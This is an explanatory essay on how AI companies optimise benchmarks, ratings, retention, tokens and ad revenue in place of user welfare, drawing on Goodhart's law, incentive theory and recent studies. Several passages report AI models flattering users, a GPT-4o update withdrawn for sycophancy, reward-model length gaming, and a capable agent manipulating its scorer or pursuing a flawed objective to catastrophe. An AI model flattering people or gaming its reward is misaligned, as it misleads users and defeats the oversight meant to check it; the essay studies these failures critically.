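# Optimising AI for human benefit or for benchmarks and adoption: how industry metrics replace user welfare

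## User benefit and the numbers that stand in for it

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) products rarely find out whether those products leave people better off, for example by making them healthier, better informed or better at their jobs. They do learn how the products score on tests, how users rate them, how often users come back and how much text users buy. These measures are proxies, quantities that people measure and pursue because their real goal is hard to measure. Proxies shape how AI companies train their models, which versions they release and where they spend money. Many proxies do track real value, but they become a problem when a company can raise them without helping anyone, or by harming its users.

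A company might build an assistant to help people write better emails, reports and letters. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to instructions. The company has four numbers available: the assistant's score on a test, the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, the number of people who use it each week, and the amount of text it sells. Any of these could rise without the users' writing improving.

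### Four numbers for one writing assistant

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. A higher score may reflect real progress, but if the model has only improved at mathematics, the gain won't help a tenant redraft a complaint to a landlord. A score can also miss differences that matter to users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model in four versions: one with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two with instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and one with no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 55% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge. When the questioner kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still finished on the right one 82% of the time, and the strongly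 agreeable version 9% of the time. The general-knowledge scores didn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone who wants honest comments on a draft.

Users click the thumbs-up based on their immediate impression of an answer, and praise makes a good impression. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version of the model gave warmer feedback on a piece of work once the user had said they liked it, in 95% of the comparisons where an AI judge saw a difference. Two hundred participants then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Those who got the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, against 4.41 for the ordinary one. Another 198 people each drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised them. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in every group, and their final quality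 did not detectably differ between groups.

A developer who replaced the accuracy-first version with the ordinary one could therefore expect users to be more satisfied and their emails to be just as good. This inference is reasonable, but it combines two separate studies. The satisfaction ratings come from the discussions, while the quality scores come from the emails, which were short, fairly easy to write, and graded by another AI model. The design also did not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it.

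Weekly users are an example of active users, the number of different people who use a product at least once in a given period. Retention is the share who come back: if 1,000 people try the assistant in one week and 300 open it again the next, its one-week retention is 30%. The maker could raise weekly users by putting the assistant's button where people press it by accident, and raise retention by making people less willing to write without help. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an experiment in which writers with AI assistance reported less mental effort, took in much more AI text and edited less than writers without it. That is convenient for writers, but one would also expect it if they were handing over the part of the work they learn from. The experiment measured effort and editing, not skill, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill declined.

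The last number is the token count. Companies measure and bill AI use in tokens, which are units of text roughly three quarters of a word long. An assistant increases the number of tokens billed when it returns three drafts where one would do, or writes a whole letter when the user wanted a comment on the second paragraph. Many users will let it write the letter. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which most of the participants with access to ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or nearly so. The review finds that, in general, AI reliably speeds up writing but does not guarantee better quality.

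### What it means for a user to be better off

There are at least three ways to define what a user gains. Economists often start with revealed preference, inferring that a person who keeps choosing the assistant over writing alone prefers it. A second way is to consider what she would say after thinking about what she gained and what she gave up by using the product. A third is to look at outcomes that somebody else could check, such as her health, skill, time and money.

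Measures of user benefit can conflict even for one person doing one task. Suppose a woman uses an assistant to write letters thanking the people who helped her through an illness. She accepts its draft every time, so judged by her choices, she is better off. The letters read well and take ten minutes each instead of an hour, so she is also better off in quality and time saved. A month later she wishes she had written them herself, because the point had been to think about what these people did for her. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), which concerns AI help with this kind of letter, describes the same trade-off. Heavier assistance lowers the barrier to writing but can also shift effort and ownership away from the writer.

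Something similar may explain the low ratings for the accuracy-first assistant. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. But their own participants rated the most accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Naveed and Fain caution against concluding from these ratings that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

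Users' choices are often good evidence of benefit, since people know things about their own lives that no company can measure. They are weaker evidence when the harm comes later or the user cannot see it. It is more useful to define user welfare as how well off a product leaves its users, according to their considered judgement and their outcomes. When the two conflict, as they do for the letter-writer, there is no formula for weighing them.

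A writing assistant also affects people who never use it, so even a full account of user welfare would leave some people out. Freelancer.com is a marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 it gave some of its paying members a button that writes a letter to match the job post. Before AI tools spread, employers valued letters tailored to the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate that making a letter one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250.

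The button succeeded by the measure of usage, since 65% of the workers with access to it used it at least once. But Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52% after the button's launch. It also fell for letters written without the button. Some of those may have been written with ChatGPT, whose maker had released a stronger model a month earlier, so the figure does not isolate the loss to people who wrote by hand. However, employers could not tell the letters apart, so a worker who had spent an hour on one would have lost credit too. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

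Galdin and Silbert then simulated an extreme case, a market in which letters carry no information. The simulated employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied the months after the real launch and found no change in wages or total hiring, a result they call preliminary.

### Why companies need proxies at all

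One reason companies do not measure user benefit directly is that it appears late. A user's writing may take months to improve or decline, and a company that updates its assistant every few weeks would have replaced the original version several times by then.

Benefit also differs between people, so an average over all users can hide a group that the product harms. According to *AI and jobs*, less skilled users gain most from AI on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Extensive AI drafting can lower the quality of skilled creative workers' output. On Freelancer.com, the button improved tailoring least for workers who already wrote well-tailored letters.

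Measuring user benefit is also expensive. Naveed and Fain recruited nearly 200 people for the email study, offered them about $20 an hour, and still could not distinguish four very different versions of an assistant by the quality of the emails. Given the margins of error, another version's emails could have been up to about 0.2 points better than the ordinary version's, or about 0.13 points worse. A company with dozens of candidate versions would need a larger study for each one. By contrast, it can collect millions of clicks within a day for almost nothing. Harm to people who do not use the product is even harder to measure, because the company usually keeps no records of them.

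### Four decisions a number can enter

A number matters to users when someone uses it to make a decision. The earliest such decision is what to train a model on. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to make some answers more likely and others less, and a score called the reward signal determines which. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer, then builds a second model to predict those preferences. The second model scores the first model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people comparing answers like flattery, the finished assistant will tend to flatter.

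Next the company decides which version to launch, usually by running an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because users are assigned by chance, a clear difference in behaviour can be attributed to the product. The test's usefulness depends on which behaviour the company chooses to compare, and the test is slow. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a programme in which each test of a conversational assistant takes seven days to produce a result and there are too few slots to test every candidate version.

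They built a proxy for the result of the A/B test. They trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict from an assistant's reply whether the user would return within six hours. They then combined its score with a few other facts about each candidate to predict how a seven-day test would show engagement, meaning observable use of the product, changing. They checked the combined score on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It was never clearly wrong about the direction of the change, while the classifier alone was clearly wrong 31 times. Most of that improvement came from knowing whether the candidate belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the model it was compared with. When both models were in the same tier, the combined score was not shown to be better than the classifier.

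Meta's staff use the score to decide which checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training) and which standing instructions to test. The score predicts whether a user will return within six hours, which is a proxy for a week's engagement, which is in turn a proxy for benefit. Li and colleagues audited the link between the score and a week's engagement with some care, but they did not test the link to benefit. They write, "Engagement is not user welfare." They note that a user may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it did not, so they reserve launch decisions for randomised experiments and human review.

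A manager dividing engineers between a writing assistant and an image generator will want to know how many people use each and how much they spend. Active users and tokens suit funding decisions like this because a finance department can compare them across products, which it cannot do with the quality of somebody's emails. In advertising, the company picks whichever figure looks best, perhaps a leaderboard place or a user count. Once customers and rivals have seen that figure, the company has a reason to keep improving it.

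### Watching a number and pursuing it

A company can watch a number without pursuing it. If the maker of the writing assistant checks retention once a quarter to see whether something has broken, a fall is a fairly reliable sign of a problem. If a team's bonuses depend on retention, the team has a reason to raise it by any means, including those that have nothing to do with writing. Training is the purest case of pursuit because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score, regardless of other effects. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model, and withdrew the update in 2025 after the model began to flatter users.

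The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks could not control inflation directly, so they began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's own account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

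The same account gives two causes of the collapse. First, people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it. Banks, for example, can easily devise new types of financial assets, according to an encyclopaedia entry quoted in McIntyre (2000). Second, the authorities who set a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may overlook manipulation. AI companies also face the second danger, since they often choose their own measures and report their own results.

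The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar argument about social statistics, in versions that go back to 1969. He held that the more officials rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, which led the contractors to teach the answers. He thought that such tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once the score became the goal.

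The best-known wording came later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the inspection of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability.

Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's, but it is also stronger than the evidence behind it. Goodhart described a tendency in a handful of monetary statistics, which does not show that every target fails or that a failing one becomes worthless. On Freelancer.com, for example, employers could learn something about a worker from a tailored cover letter when tailoring took effort, and they learned less once a button could do it. About half of the link between tailoring and callbacks remained, but the link with job offers disappeared. Researchers use formal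 models of proxy failure to study how much of a measure's value survives when people pursue it, and when that pursuit starts to do damage.

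## Why pursuing a measure can reduce what it was meant to track

A measure can stop tracking its goal for several reasons, and a fix for one may not address another. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four variants of the problem: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. This scheme deals mainly with one measure and one goal, so it does little to explain what people neglect while they try to raise the measure. Economists have studied that neglect since the early 1990s, and recent work applies their theory to AI benchmarks.

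### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

The regressional variant requires only an imprecise measure. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of its writing assistant and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. Each score is the version's true quality plus some noise, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If quality and noise vary by the same amount across versions, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores ten points above average is likely to be only about five points better than average. Keeping the winner is still better than picking a version at random, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score.

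El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur, and that long tails make harm more likely. For example, a test might usually be off by a point or two but score one version in a thousand thirty points too high, because the test questions slipped into that version's training text. The test is fairly safe for choosing between a few versions, but a company that compares thousands will tend to pick the one with the inflated score.

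The extremal variant appears when a company pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Suppose users prefer faster versions of the assistant, and the company has tried versions that take five to twenty seconds to answer. A version built to answer in one second might manage it only by skipping the document the user attached. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range, so data from inside it give little warning. Manheim and Garrabrant add a second form, in which the underlying relationship stays the same but the company's understanding of it is too simple. For example, a little praise may make criticism easier to take, and a straight line may fit users' ratings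 well until praise crowds out the criticism.

In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict people's preferences may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training a chatbot on those predictions then produces longer answers that are no better. A person choosing between two existing answers might still be right to pick the longer one, since it may well contain more information. But telling the chatbot to write longer answers breaks the correlation, because the added length doesn't come from added information.

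The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. If a leaderboard decides which models get attention, AI companies have a reason to raise their rank by any means available, including testing several private variants and publishing only the best. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between cases where someone exploits a measure that others happen to use and cases where the measure's user creates the incentive. They name the second kind after a story about colonial India, in which the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. The second party need not be hostile. Workers on Freelancer.com used a button to generate tailored cover letters because they wanted a job, and employers lost a useful signal as a result.

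An AI model could itself be the second party, if it learned to manipulate the system that scores it. The 2022 scaling paper describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this and warns against extrapolating its results to models that can. The variants often occur together but call for different remedies. For instance, a longer, less noisy test reduces regressional error, but companies can still game it.

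### How rewards move effort between tasks

Someone rewarded for a task can respond by working harder at it or by cheating, and if they have a second task, they can also take time from that one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of this choice. An agent works for a principal and divides effort between tasks at some personal cost. The principal sees noisy signals of performance, perhaps for only some of the tasks, and pays the agent according to those signals.

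Their main illustration is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. Suppose a test measures basic skills (task 1) and nothing measures higher-order thinking (task 2). If the test is exact, the best reward for each extra point on it is

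B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on task 2 gets harder as the teacher does more of it. When the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive, so the best reward is smaller than B₁ and can even be zero or negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is larger than B₁. In either case, noise in the test shrinks the reward if the teacher dislikes risk.

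Sometimes the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for performance. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but may have no way to measure care and courtesy. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without some attention to these, and that the builder minds only how much attention the job takes in total, not how it is divided. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to attend only to speed. They also assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks, so a fixed fee works better. This assumption is reasonable for salaried engineers at an AI company, but harder to apply to a model in training, which changes only in response to its training signal.

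Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks, so that one worker does the easily measured ones, with strong rewards for performance, and another does the rest. An AI company could give one team a target for speed and make a second team, with no numerical target, responsible for the quality of drafts. But both teams would be changing the same assistant, so the first team could still make the drafts worse.

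The cited evidence comes from other industries. Fast-food franchisees, who benefit from the long-term value of their outlets, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. This fits the theory, since a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the outlet's long-term value. However, the comparison is not an experiment and does not isolate the cause.

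### A benchmark as an incentive scheme

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this theory to AI benchmarks, with the benchmark's designer as the principal and a lab that trains models as the agent. Benchmarks usually give equal weight to every item, meaning each question or task, by reporting a plain average. Haupt and colleagues work out which weights would serve society best, given that labs respond to them.

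Suppose a benchmark has m items and a lab has n ways to improve its model. These might include pretraining (learning from a large body of text), supervised fine-tuning (learning from examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning. The vector a lists the lab's effort on each activity, and the vector y lists the model's score on each item. One equation links them:

y = Aa + ε

The matrix A has a row for each item and a column for each activity. Each entry is the number of points that one unit of effort on that activity adds to that item. The term ε is random noise with an average of zero. Its covariance matrix, Σ, gives how noisy each item is and whether errors on different items are correlated.

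Effort costs the lab ½aᵀCa, where the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. The diagonal entries of the matrix C set how steeply the cost of each activity rises. An off-diagonal entry is positive if effort on one activity raises the cost of another, and negative if it lowers it.

The designer publishes one overall score, vᵀy, in which the vector v lists the weight on each item. The lab wants a high score but dislikes risk, to a degree that the number r expresses. Under the standard form of risk aversion that Haupt and colleagues use, the lab chooses a to maximise

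vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The first term is the expected score, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is a penalty for the score's variance. The third does not contain a, so it does not affect the lab's choice of effort once the weights are set. The lab increases each activity until a little more would add as much to its costs as to its score. At that point Aᵀv = Ca. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the lab's effort:

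a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

Substituting this effort into the first equation gives expected scores of AC⁻¹Aᵀv. Haupt and colleagues write M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ, so the expected scores are Mv and the cost of effort is ½vᵀMv. An entry of M is large when the same activities can raise both of its items at a low cost of effort.

The vector w lists the value to society of one more point on each item. The designer wants the total value of the improvements, minus the lab's costs and the risk it bears, to be as large as possible:

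W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

At the maximum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to W, which means that Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0. Collecting the terms in v gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With one item and one activity, this reduces to v* = xw/(x + rs), where x is the only entry of M and s is the variance of the noise. The item's weight, v*, equals its value to society, w, when there is no noise, and half that value when x equals rs. An item should therefore get more weight when people value what it tests, when labs can easily improve on it, or when its score is reliable.

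The formula has the same form when two labs compete for a prize that goes to the higher scorer, but a number that depends on the size of the prize replaces r. This number can be negative, in which case noisier items get extra weight. Noise makes the outcome depend less on effort, which is useful if a large prize has led both labs to spend more than the results are worth.

### A worked example with two tasks

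Suppose that a lab can make its assistant's answers more pleasant (task one) or more accurate (task two), and that society values a point on these at 0.2 and 0.8. A is the identity matrix, so a unit of effort on one task adds one point to that task and nothing to the other. There is no noise. The tasks compete, with costs given by

C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The inverse of this matrix is [[1.33, −0.67], [−0.67, 1.33]]. Effort is measured relative to what the lab would do with no benchmark, so a negative number means the lab does less than that.

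If the benchmark rewards only pleasantness, v is (1, 0) and the lab's effort is (1.33, −0.67). Welfare before costs is 0.2 × 1.33 + 0.8 × (−0.67), or −0.27. The published score rises by 1.33 points, but society is worse off than it would be without the benchmark. If the designer uses the welfare weights instead, effort is (−0.27, 0.93) and welfare before costs is 0.69. A plain average of the two tasks gives a result between these two.

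| Weights on the two tasks | Effort on the two tasks | Welfare before costs | Cost of effort | Welfare after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness only (1, 0) | (1.33, −0.67) | −0.27 | 0.67 | −0.93 |
| Plain average (0.5, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Welfare weights (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.27, 0.93) | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The best weights change if accuracy is hard to measure. Suppose the noise in the accuracy score, multiplied by r, equals 1, while the pleasantness score remains exact. The formula then gives a weight of 0 on pleasantness and 0.4 on accuracy. Although society puts some value on pleasantness and the benchmark measures it perfectly, the designer should not reward it, because any reward would draw effort away from accuracy. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on accuracy shrinks to zero and the weight on pleasantness falls to −0.2, which matches Holmstrom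 and Milgrom's expression, 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5. In practice, a lab could deliberately make its answers less pleasant to avoid such a penalty. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an agent can freely lower a score like this, the best policy can be to offer no reward.

Even a designer who knows the right welfare weights may not want to train a model on them directly. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The software did better, judged by those weights, when they trained it without the weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards than when they penalised misses 99 times as heavily during training. This was true at every stage of training and in every run, and they found a similar result in a second task, sorting images into categories.

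Their explanation is that the same training signal shapes both how well the software tells cases apart and what it chooses to report. The heavy penalty for missed cases pushes it to report a high chance of pneumonia for almost any doubtful X-ray. Learning to distinguish those X-rays then does little to improve its training score. In these applications, the welfare weights were a poor guide for training the software, even though they were the right standard for judging the finished product.

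### Checking benchmark items against workers' wishes

To apply their formula, Haupt and colleagues needed an estimate of w, the value of each item to society. They used WORKBank, a survey in which 1,500 workers rated tasks by how much they wanted AI to automate them and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. They then examined OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. An AI model matched each benchmark item to the five work activities, from a list of 24, that the item drew on most.

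Most items involved getting, processing and analysing information or solving problems. When the AI judge's matches were based on what a system would need to do the task alone, only 6% of the weighted matches went to activities where workers welcomed AI as both a replacement and a helper. Between 27% and 29% went to activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement, whether AI was assumed to work alone or with a person.

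Mathematical items did badly by this standard. Of the 317 items compared, 52 were mathematical. For each of these, at least one general-knowledge item did at least as well on both measures of workers' wishes and better on one.

Haupt and colleagues used a family of small models, which differed in how much of each type of training they had received, to estimate the resources needed to improve each item. Supervised fine-tuning was the most efficient way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning about a third, and pretraining 14%. Items in the pretraining group typically took 29 times the resources to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. A lab that wants to raise a plain average would therefore concentrate on the items that fine-tuning can improve.

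The study measured noise by comparing copies of a model that differed only in the random settings used during training. Scores varied most on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage and includes wrong answers designed to fool weak models. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

The findings on workers' wishes are the most relevant to user welfare but also the least secure. When Haupt and colleagues replaced the AI judge with one from another company, the new ranking of items correlated with the original at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for AI as a helper. Counting an item's five activities equally, instead of giving most weight to the first, reduced the automation figure to 0.33. The result for mathematics is more secure because it also appeared in a check on 28 items that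 two people labelled by hand.

Workers' wishes are also only part of welfare, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge. An accountant may not want AI to analyse data for her but may still benefit from a medicine that mathematical AI helped to develop. The estimates of cost and noise come from models far smaller than the leading ones, so they may be wrong in either direction. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a full set of best weights for OLMES or test whether labs would change their behaviour if a benchmark adopted new weights. The audit is mainly useful for finding items that deserve a second look.

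### Leaving something out of the proxy

The formula for v* can only reweight what a benchmark already contains. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy leaves out something people care about. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only J of these attributes, where J < L.

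In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content. It values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is the hardest. The company includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

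Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality and 7 for each of the other two, a total of 16. As it steadily raises the proxy, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The total then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which leaves a total of about 14. The company is then worse off than if it had never switched the system on, even though its metric rose throughout.

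The loss in this example stops there, because the system would gain nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worlds in which omitted attributes can keep falling. It starts from these assumptions:

- The person's utility, U(s), is continuous and increases with every attribute of the state of the world, s.
- A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is now a limit on resources. C is also continuous and increases with every attribute, and each attribute has a lower bound.
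- The machine keeps one fixed proxy, which is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes. The machine eventually pushes this proxy as high as the limits allow, or upwards without end if there is no maximum.

For any level of utility u, however low, the theorem guarantees that pursuing any such proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be compact, which here means closed and bounded, so no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world stays feasible and at least that good. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a lower bound below some threshold, which depends on u, the proxy and the attribute.

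The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every incomplete proxy. If the condition fails, a machine could pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give three simpler conditions that together ensure compactness. The first is that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The second is that an extra unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The third is that the utility gained per unit of resources never increases as an attribute grows, and eventually falls towards zero. Diminishing returns of this sort are common. For example, an app's second notification of the day may be useful, but its fiftieth is very unlikely to be.

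The theorem assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy or switches the machine off, so I would not read it as a forecast for any particular product.

### When pursuing a proxy is harmless

A narrow target does little damage when the tasks help each other. If the off-diagonal entries of C in the worked example are −0.5 instead of 0.5, rewarding task one alone produces effort of (1.33, 0.67). Welfare before costs is then 0.80, because effort on the rewarded task makes the other one easier. Training an assistant to read long documents might work like this, since it could help with both checking contracts and writing summaries. Even when the tasks compete mildly, rewarding only task one produces positive welfare before costs, as long as the off-diagonal entry is below 0.25 with these welfare weights.

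Weak pressure can also be safe. In the recommendation example, the company gained from the proxy until the total reached 20, and would have done well to stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a proxy raise utility if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use, and the machine does not waste resources. People can then revise the proxy before the machine has moved too far, and repeat the process, provided the machine changes things slowly enough for them to react.

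Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed and flawed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces something of value. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to do much damage, since it would struggle even to get a change accepted. The danger comes from an agent competent enough to find extreme ways of raising its score.

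Even weak pressure to improve a measure does harm when the first step already reduces welfare. In the original worked example, a weight of only 0.1 on task one reduces welfare by 0.027 before costs. The loss is a tenth as large, but the company gains nothing by accepting it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that a proxy can be unsafe even if it omits only one attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends their framework to a machine whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which its proxy can still be catastrophic.

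Keeping the list of omitted attributes short still helps, because people can monitor them. If those attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the rest as the person does, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. For example, a company that trains its assistant to write faster could reject any version that makes more factual errors than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this approach to be difficult in general, because the attributes a proxy omits are probably numerous and many of them unknown.

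## How revenue and competition choose the number a firm pursues

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the machine's proxy as given. In a company, someone chooses the proxy, and the choice depends largely on how the company earns money. Advertisers pay for people's attention, subscribers pay a flat fee for access, and business customers often pay for each token they use. Some companies earn money in all three ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one pillar of the company's business, alongside subscriptions and usage-based access for developers.

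### Advertising pays for attention

A company that sells advertising earns roughly

users × visits per user × ads per visit × price per ad

The maker of the writing assistant could attract users by helping them write well. It could also get more visits by sending reminders, or show more ads by drawing out each conversation. The price of an ad depends on how likely the reader is to buy something, so an ad shown to someone writing a wedding invitation would probably sell for more than one shown to someone writing a letter of condolence.

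Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to an opinion article from Advisor Perspectives (2026). A company with that business would naturally try to predict return visits, as Meta's researchers did with their six-hour classifier.

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads below ChatGPT's answers to American users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI says it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads (Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). Advertisers learn only totals, such as the number of views or clicks.

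By the end of August the business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers and more than 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December the company's finance chief said the annual rate was $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that pace will last, because the figure is projected from a short busy period to twelve months.

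Google seems likely to follow. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reports that its Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August. The company has already tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. It is now hiring an engineering director to develop ads for Gemini that would draw on several messages in a chat, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) links the plan to slowing growth in Google's existing advertising business.

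Advertising does reward some benefit to users. It pays for a free service that people on low incomes can use, which is OpenAI's main argument for advertising. An ad may also show someone a product they are glad to find. An assistant that nobody finds useful will lose its audience and then its advertisers.

OpenAI has also promised, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), that ads do not influence answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system writes the reply and another selects the ad. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer, but it does not affect whether OpenAI trains the model to give answers that bring people back.

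Advisor Perspectives considered the promise about time spent harder to keep than the others. Even if OpenAI keeps it, the promise covers only part of what advertising rewards. OpenAI had already said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users do what they came for, but that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It can sell as many ads over ten short visits as in one long one. During the advertising pilot, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users dismissed few ads. Those measures would probably reveal irritation with the ads, but they might miss a slow change in the answers.

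*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI also changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026 and now accepts some health and finance advertisers. The original plan also kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but that restriction is separate from the change in who may advertise.

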